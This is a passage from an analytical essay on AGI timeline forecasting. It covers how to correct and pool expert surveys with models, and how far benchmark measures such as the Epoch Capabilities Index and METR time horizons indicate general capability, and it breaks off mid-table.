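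where *f* is the ratio of actual to expected waits in the record and *w*, between 0 and 1, is how far the forecaster trusts that ratio to apply. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, which was 24 years away. Suppose their record suggests that things take half as long as they expect:

| Trust in the correction (*w*) | Corrected wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 years | 2050 |
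| 1/3 | 19 years | 2045 |
| 1 | 12 years | 2038 |

No data settle the value of *w*, but the AI Digest survey results support a low one. The record may also justify widening a forecast without moving its median earlier. If a quarter of a group's milestones arrive before their 10% dates, as in the 2022 ESPAI, a forecaster can treat the group's 10% date for HLMI as more like a 15% or 20% date.

Correcting optimistic forecasts works the same way, with *f* above 1. Todd's rule for company leaders amounts to multiplying their predicted waits by one to three, so "two years" becomes two to six. But the rule comes from predictions made about six months ahead, and nobody has tested it on longer ones. If progress runs at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, an event that the scenario places two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. This assumes that the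 percentage stays the same, but much of the scenario's later speed depends on AI accelerating its own development.

Forecasters also correct their errors. By the end of 2025, Todd had fixed both causes of the low benchmark forecasts, and he was more accurate afterwards. ESPAI's respondents moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier after the surprises of 2022 and 2023. Anyone who applies a correction based on the 2022 answers to a later survey is shortening timelines that the respondents have already shortened for the same reason.

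## Combining a survey with an independent model

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 50% chance that AI reaches some target by the end of 2030, while a survey gives 15% after any correction for respondents' past errors. How far the forecaster should move from 50% toward 15% depends mainly on how accurate each source is and how much their errors overlap. The formula for combining the two estimates usually matters less.

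### Reasons to defer and reasons not to

Philosophers have long argued about a simpler version of this problem. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen concludes that both should become much less confident in their own figure. Adam Elga defended a similar position, the "equal weight view". Thomas Kelly objected that the friend who added correctly has better grounds for their answer, and so needn't revise it as much. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who model AI timelines, because they can't yet tell whether their own answer is right.

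The equal weight view applies to peers, meaning people who are about equally informed and equally reliable on the question. Survey respondents and modelers are not obviously peers. Researchers know the technology firsthand, but most have no training in forecasting. Todd found that they have recently predicted slower progress than occurred, though their predictions were better than superforecasters'. A modeler may have spent months on a question that respondents answered in a minute or two, but has no track record on AGI dates either.

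The main argument for deference is that one mistake can affect every step of a long calculation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) calibrated the AI Futures Project's model in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates for Automated Coder (AC), which the team took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the same people had chosen the parameters each time, and each version used the same underlying model. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

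If METR is right, the hidden error made the model's dates too late. ESPAI's dates are even later, so averaging the two would have made the forecast worse. A modeler who suspects a mistake but doesn't know its direction should widen the curve. Moving its center toward a survey makes sense only if the respondents are likely to have avoided the mistake.

Deferring to someone is easier to justify when they have seen evidence that the forecaster can't. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis and have to decide how much to trust it. The AI Futures forecasters trusted it a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November, all of them thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they named METR's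 report as the biggest single influence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. The question is fair because a report that a forecaster fully expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who defers to METR's estimate should also adopt its uncertainty range of 1.3x to 3x.

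More discussion doesn't always settle who should defer to whom. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument. By then each side had heard the other's reasons, so missing information probably explains little of their remaining disagreement. At least one side was judging the shared evidence badly, and nobody can be sure which until the events happen, so there is reason to give both some weight.

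### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Statisticians have studied how to combine such forecasts since at least the 1960s. Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considered a decision-maker who consults several experts and needs one distribution at the end. The simplest method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. If *m* is the model's probability, *s* is the survey's and *w* is the weight on the survey, then

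*p* = (1 − *w*)*m* + *ws*.

Equal weights give 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = (1 − *w*) log[*m*/(1 − *m*)] + *w* log[*s*/(1 − *s*)].

With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the odds. The model's odds are 1 and the survey's are 15/85, or 0.176. The square root of their product is 0.42, which is a probability of 29.6%.

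| Weight on the survey | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 43% | 41.4% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 29.6% |

In this example, the weight matters far more than the formula. But as with ESPAI's extreme answers, the formulas diverge when one of the probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which logarithmic pooling combines 0.1% and 50% into about 3%, while linear pooling gives 25%. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that logarithmic pooling gives weight to an expert's low probabilities and typically does better on real data. Giving weight to a low probability helps if the expert had good evidence for it. But a survey respondent who writes 0.1% may only have meant "very unlikely", and logarithmic pooling then gives a careless answer a lot of influence.

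*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each formula also has an inconsistency. With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the forecaster pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Updating the two forecasts separately raises them to 75% and 34.6%, which average 54.8%. Pooling them first gives 32.5%, which the same evidence raises to 59.1%. Logarithmic pooling gives 55.8% in either order.

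With logarithmic pooling, the probability of an event can depend on how the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. Suppose the model gives 85% by the end of 2047 and the survey gives 50%. Pooling these gives 70.4%. But if the forecaster pools the whole distribution over three periods (up to 2030, 2031–2047 and later) and adds the first two, the total is 69.5%. Linear pooling gives the same total both ways.

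No formula can avoid both problems. The resulting inconsistencies are small, but they are real for a forecaster who adopts the pooled result as a belief. Some statisticians, including Genest and Zidek (1986) in *Combining Probability Distributions*, have doubted that such inconsistencies matter, because a pooled distribution isn't in itself any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. A workable rule is to pool the cumulative probabilities separately for each year and always in the same way, which produces a curve that never falls with either formula.

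### Averaging curves and averaging dates

People often combine timelines by averaging the medians. This sounds like the same operation as averaging the curves, but it gives a different forecast. Here are two invented curves that match the running example:

| By the end of | Model | Survey | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 32.5% | 30% |
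| 2035 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2047 | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 70% |
| 2080 | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 84% |

Both pools have a median at the end of 2035. The model's median is the end of 2030 and the survey's is the end of 2047, so the average of the medians is the middle of 2039, more than three years later. Averaging the dates for other percentiles in the same way produces a complete curve, which differs from the linear pool in shape as well as position (with straight lines between the points in the table):

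| Chance of arrival | Linear pool of the curves | Average of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | March 2030 | August 2032 |
| 50% | End of 2035 | Mid-2039 |
| 75% | Mid-2064 | Mid-2058 |

Averaging the curves keeps the model's high chance of an early arrival and the survey's high chance of a very late one, while averaging the dates pulls both ends toward the middle. In an extreme case, one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is certain it will arrive between 2046 and 2056. Averaging their dates gives 2037 to 2044, a period that both rule out.

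Averaging dates can still be sensible if the two sources are based on the same view of how AI will develop and differ only through small errors about how long it takes. It is a poor choice if they are based on rival theories, such as "present methods are enough" and "AGI needs several more breakthroughs", because a compromise date represents neither theory. It is also impossible when a curve never reaches the percentile in question. For example, a forecaster who gives 15% to "never" has no 90th percentile. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the linear pool as the usual method for combining whole distributions, and it is the safer default for AI timelines.

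### The survey as a noisy signal

A pool needs a weight, but the formula doesn't show where the weight should come from. In the 1970s the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed treating an expert's stated probability as an observation, like a reading from an instrument of known quality. Robert Jacobs's review, *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995), calls this the "supra Bayesian" approach. The decision-maker starts with a prior, here the model's forecast, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

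new odds = model's odds × P(survey result | arrival by 2030) / P(survey result | no arrival by 2030).

The forecaster has to estimate how likely researchers were to give a figure around 15% if the target is four years away, and how likely if it is further off. If it is four years away, many of them should have seen signs of it, so the forecaster might put the chance of such a low figure at 30%. If it is further off, the chance might be 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, which lowers the forecaster's probability that the target is four years away from 50% to 37.5%.

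A forecaster can use the same reasoning to check a pool. An equal-weight logarithmic pool moves the odds from 1 to 0.42, which is equivalent to updating on the survey result with a likelihood ratio of 0.42. This implies that researchers were 2.4 times as likely to give this answer if the target will not be reached by 2030 as they were if it will. A forecaster who finds this too strong should give the survey a smaller weight. A weight of 20% corresponds to a ratio of 0.71, and 10% to 0.84.

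Unlike either pool, Bayes' rule can also produce a forecast outside the range of the two sources. Suppose the same group gave 3% a year ago and gives 15% now, and the modeler had expected no change. The survey is then evidence for an earlier arrival, and the modeler might be right to raise the forecast above the model's 50%, even though 15% is well below it.

Shared errors need a further step. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger gave a formula for combining two unbiased forecasts whose errors are correlated. If *σₘ* and *σₛ* are the typical sizes of the model's and the survey's errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the best weight on the survey is

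*w* = (*σₘ*² − *ρσₘσₛ*) / (*σₘ*² + *σₛ*² − 2*ρσₘσₛ*).

Because errors in timelines tend to be multiples rather than fixed numbers of years, it makes sense to apply this to the logarithm of the wait. At the end of 2026, the model's median wait is four years and the survey's is 21. If the survey's typical error is one and a half times the model's, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the survey | Combined wait | Median date |
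|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 6.7 years | 2033 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 5.1 years | Early 2032 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 4 years | End of 2030 |

A survey that is less accurate than the model therefore loses weight quickly as their errors become more correlated. At correlations above two thirds, the formula gives the survey a negative weight, because the gap between the two forecasts is then mainly evidence about the error they share. Nobody knows these correlations well enough to use a negative weight, so zero is a sensible floor.

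### How many independent opinions a survey contains

The survey's own error depends on how many independent opinions it contains. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI read many of the same papers, saw the same product releases and answered the same questions. If one of these misled them, it misled a lot of them in the same direction, and adding more respondents doesn't cancel the error. The formula that reduced five related benchmarks to about one also applies to people. When *n* respondents have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they count as

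*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent respondents. At *r* = 0.3, that is 2,778 / 834.1, or about 3.3.

Nearly all of that effective number comes from the first few respondents. At the same correlation, ten respondents count as 2.7 and a hundred count as 3.3, and no number of respondents can count as more than 1/*r*. Halving the correlation to 0.15 would double the effective number to 6.6. Finding respondents who work from different information is therefore better than finding more of the same kind.

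Correlated errors make the average much less precise. Suppose a typical respondent's date is wrong by 20 years. If the errors were independent, the average of 2,778 dates would typically be wrong by about five months. At *r* = 0.3, it would typically be wrong by √0.3 × 20, or about 11 years. This is another reason not to read the narrow band on ESPAI's published curve as the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

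The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring *r* would require knowing the respondents' errors, and so the true date. We can't determine *r* from the wide spread of ESPAI answers either, because the spread would be the same if every respondent had answered ten years too late.

The survey counts as 3.3 people, but giving it 3.3 times the model's weight is right only if the modeler is about as accurate as a typical respondent and shares none of the group's common error. At *r* = 0.3, the survey average has about 55% of a single respondent's typical error, so a modeler with a smaller error than that is more accurate than the survey average.

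Models have the same problem in a worse form. If a model's structure contains a mistake, running it 10,000 times with different parameters repeats that mistake in every run. The agreement between the AI Futures Project's three methods in August was weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would have been. Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But the people behind these forecasts were reacting to many of the same AI systems, so the three shifts are not fully independent evidence.

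### Weights that forecasters have chosen

In practice, forecasters mostly choose weights by judgment. Epoch AI published an unusually open example, based on forecasts from around 2022. Eight staff members rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated, and Epoch AI averaged their answers:

| Forecast | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 |
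|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has written on AI timelines | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 44% |
| The 2022 ESPAI | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 40% |

Epoch AI gave the survey of 738 researchers (ESPAI) less weight than either of the two individuals' forecasts. Some staff rated the survey's method poorly, partly because it was the only one of the five forecasts that depended on who chose to respond. The weighted geometric mean of the odds gave 57% by 2050. Leaving ESPAI out would have given 59%, and raising its weight to one half would have given 49%, so even a large disagreement over how much to trust the survey would have moved this forecast by only about ten points.

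Epoch AI pooled explicit models differently, with a linear average. Its reason was that each model starts from its own assumptions, so the overall probability is a sum:

P(arrival) = P(assumptions 1) × P(arrival | assumptions 1) + P(assumptions 2) × P(arrival | assumptions 2) + …

This is a good argument for linear pooling of rival models, but it holds only if exactly one set of assumptions is true. All of them may be false, and weights that add up to one assign no probability to that. The staff also disagreed much more about the models than about ESPAI. Their weights for Cotra's biological-anchors model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.

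The sources overlapped as well. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of the biological-anchors model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Staff who trusted Cotra's model also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast. The two tables therefore contain fewer than ten independent views, and combining them into one forecast would count Cotra's reasoning at least twice.

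Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift, which he chose partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, shows how much deference on a single input can matter. The figure applies to uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds. Lifland and colleagues had calculated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the same quantity from Anthropic's staff surveys. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the level for AC at 20x, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings. AC arrives in May 2028 if each doubling takes five months, six months later than the November 2027 date implied by 3.6 months.

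If the colleagues had in mind a doubling time of seven months, an estimate of five months would give their view a weight of about 40%. That is far more than Epoch AI's staff gave to hundreds of surveyed researchers, but it isn't unreasonable, because Kokotajlo knew the two colleagues' reasoning and past work, and the 3.6-month figure came from self-reports that he expected to be biased upward. Deferring on an input also lets readers see what changed and reverse it if they disagree.

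Forecasters with no such knowledge of their sources can reasonably start from equal weights. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with more complex ones. One reason is that elaborate weights need good estimates of each source's error, which a few past results don't provide. AI timelines have even fewer results to learn from, which favors simple weights, though not equal ones when there is a specific reason to distrust one of the sources.

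### When a survey should get almost no weight

A survey deserves almost no weight if its result would have been much the same whatever the truth. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in older predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever people made them, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. ESPAI's recent answers don't fit that pattern. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from about 38 years in the 2022 survey to 24 in the 2023 one, so its respondents are reacting to something.

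The survey's weight should also be close to zero when the model already includes what the respondents know. If a modeler set the rate of algorithmic progress by interviewing AI researchers, pooling the result with a survey of similar researchers would count their expertise twice. Surveys older than the model's main evidence also deserve little weight, because the modeler has seen everything the respondents had seen and more. And a survey about FAOL is weak evidence about the date of AC, since someone can expect coding to be automated soon and physical work to take another fifty years.

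Respondents' reasons can be valuable even when their dates are not. If many researchers expect a shortage of training data to slow progress, and the model has no term for data, the modeler should add one and see how much the forecast changes. The model then reflects the researchers' concern, so giving their later dates extra weight because of the shortage would count it twice.

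## Whether narrow benchmark results show progress toward general capability

Expert surveys can ask about general capability directly, but most models of AI progress start from benchmark results, which measure something much narrower. A forecaster therefore has to decide what a record score in coding or mathematics implies about other abilities. That depends on how much more likely the score is if general capability is near than if only the tested skill has advanced.

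Suppose a new model scores 90% on a hard biology exam. A forecaster thinks such a score had an 80% chance of occurring by now if Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is less than three years away. The forecaster also thinks it had a 60% chance if TED-AI is much further off, because developers train heavily on exam questions. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, which raises the forecaster's probability that TED-AI is less than three years away from 30% to only 36%.

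### Chess and Go

A single test score may tell us less about an AI's general ability than about a person's. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also write a clear letter and follow an argument, because those abilities tend to go together in people and nobody has time to memorize the answer to every possible question. An AI's abilities needn't go together in the same way, and it can practice on millions of examples.

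In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers or hold a conversation, though any person who beat Kasparov could have done both.

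Many researchers then looked to Go, which has too many possible moves for that kind of search and whose best players talk about intuition. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules, which showed that the training method was general. The resulting skill was still specific to one game, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The method also relied on a perfect simulator and a clear winner at the end of every game, which few jobs provide.

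In hindsight, both victories were nearly as likely if general AI was decades away as if it was close, because narrower methods were enough to win. Before treating a new result as evidence of progress toward general AI, a forecaster should check whether narrower methods could also explain it.

### Why scores on many tests rise together

Language models differ from AlphaGo in that a single model takes all the tests, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Statisticians measure this by looking for one underlying factor that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores. If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, and their scores are on a common scale, the largest factor explains a share

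[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*

of the total variation. For ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, that is 7.3/10, or 73%. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one factor explained roughly 80% of the variation across a set of standard language-model benchmarks.

Progress on one benchmark has usually come with progress on others, which is evidence that the skills they test are linked. But some of this correlation would exist even if the skills were unrelated. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models have had more computing power and more training on every popular kind of test, so their scores would rise together anyway. A fairer check compares models released at about the same time. If the models that are unusually good at coding are also unusually good at tasks nobody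 trained them on, the skills probably share a cause.

The common factor also reflects only the abilities that the benchmarks test. If none of them involves managing a project for six months, a strong common factor is weak evidence about whether a model could manage one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses the shared factor as a number. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks so that it can compare models from different years. Models from 2022 would all score near zero on a test hard enough for current models, and the tests from 2022 are now too easy. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B's results.

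The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles:

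| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is 2 ln 4 / *α*. A jump from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI therefore reflects the same gain in general capability as a jump from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all these values together with Bayesian methods and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about the model's capability.

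The fit uses no release dates or computing budgets, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. That makes the index useful for measuring changes in pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect rapid accelerations. As Cotra explains, METR relied partly on an internal version of the ECI to find that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

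The ECI can't show that one number is enough to describe a model, because its formula assumes that it is. Suppose two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in planning, both have difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. A model that scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second has a capability of 164 in mathematics and 150 in planning. With equal noise in both, the best single value is about 157, which predicts 67% on each test, too low for mathematics and too high for planning. If the next model improves only at mathematics, its ECI will still rise.

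ECI points have no natural meaning either, and no value on the scale corresponds to TED-AI. Epoch AI converts an ECI value back into the score a model should get on each benchmark, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much useful work a model with those scores could do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it, in three steps:

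1. It collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. It runs each AI six times on every task. The scoring is automatic, but people review runs in which the AI may have cheated.
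3. It fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* identifies this as a logistic curve, the same kind that the ECI uses. For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *h*,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values give *β* = ln 4 / log₂(137/25), or about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

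GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR extended its chart in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a human work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, presumably at 50% success, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

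A one-week horizon means that an AI succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people a week, though agents usually finish much faster than people do. That rate is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

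### How solid the horizon figures are

The longest tasks are the scarcest, which matters more as models improve. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

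A task's length also isn't quite the same as its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who estimates a doubling time from the years when models made the easier gain will get one that is too short.

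The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats each task's time as exact, even if it comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

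The growth trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length, at least for tasks like METR's. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single time horizon for "AI" is therefore an average over software tasks, and the horizon in some occupations could be a hundredth as long.

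### What automatic grading leaves out

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, because grading by hand is slow and expensive. These tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

A program can pass every test and still be unusable. In a 2025 study of 18 real software tasks, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its code was ready to merge without further work. Models have improved a lot since then. On SWE-bench, human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests, for reasons such as poor quality and ignoring the project's conventions (summarized in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*). At that rate, a model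 that scores 80% on the benchmark would fix about 40% of issues in a form the project would accept. Some of this gap should be easy to close, because a project can give the AI its conventions, so forecasters shouldn't assume the gap will stay this large.

Developers also train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success, so it most improves performance on tasks that are easy to score. Sometimes benchmark questions leak into the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark, and several models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time scored nearly as well on them as on the originals, which suggests that leaks distort comparisons between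 models more than they explain overall progress.

In November, METR tried to measure what these tests miss. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had noticed a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

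Researchers often describe such uneven abilities as "jagged", a term that Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Toner's example is an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. A profile would also be more useful to forecasters than an average, because TED-AI requires expert ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, and an average can hide a model's weakest skills.

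### Results on real work

Companies that use AI for their own research can measure success on work that nobody designed as a test. In October 2026, by OpenAI's estimate, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives results by how long a person would need. A logistic curve through the two time bands, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for March and October:

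| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they rely on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

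The type of task matters at least as much as its length. The drop in success rate from 79% to 25% between the two kinds of work divides the odds of success by 11. On October's curve, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to reduce the odds that much, assuming both kinds of work take people similar amounts of time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data like these to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

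The gap is important, but several things contribute to it. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company estimates how long its own staff would take. When METR compared the two groups on issues from its own code, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because they require a password the agent lacks or their instructions omit something essential. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which shortens the measured horizon by a factor of about five to eight. If more than 20% are, even a perfect agent can't have an 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection and two others, that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

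These corrections could account for most of the 33-fold gap, but the benchmark figure would still be the wrong one for a forecaster to use. A company that wants to replace its engineers needs an AI that can cope with missing instructions and old code, since its engineers do so every day. The definition of Automated Coder (AC) depends on what such a company would choose, so OpenAI's figures are closer to the target than METR's.

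There is less evidence from paid work outside AI companies, and much of it is old. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in the autumn of 2025, professionals compared AI output with human work on tasks from 44 occupations. They rated the best model's output as good as the human work or better in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, released at about the same time by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The same generation of AI could thus look nearly equal to a professional on well-defined assignments but almost useless on whole projects. Both results predate every current model, so they don't show how well today's models would do.

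In late 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is one small research organization judging its own kind of work, but it is direct evidence that even the top-scoring models still fall short of a competent employee in at least some jobs.

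### Mathematics as the test case

AI made its most spectacular progress in 2026 in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Leaked answers can't explain results like these, because the problems had not been solved before. The results also came from the broad family of methods behind AI's gains in coding, whereas Deep Blue's chess chips led to little else.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to current training methods. A computer can check a proof exactly, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts, and thousands of agents can search for a valid proof at once. Few important decisions in business or medicine allow this kind of learning or search.

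A forecaster can weigh these points by comparing three hypotheses instead of two. The first is that present methods will soon reach nearly all cognitive work, the second that they will reach only work with checkable answers, and the third that they stall even there. The probabilities below are invented, and the last two columns add METR's finding that models did poorly on judgment tasks:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the mathematics results | After the mathematics | Chance of the judgment results | After both |
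|---|---|---|---|---|---|
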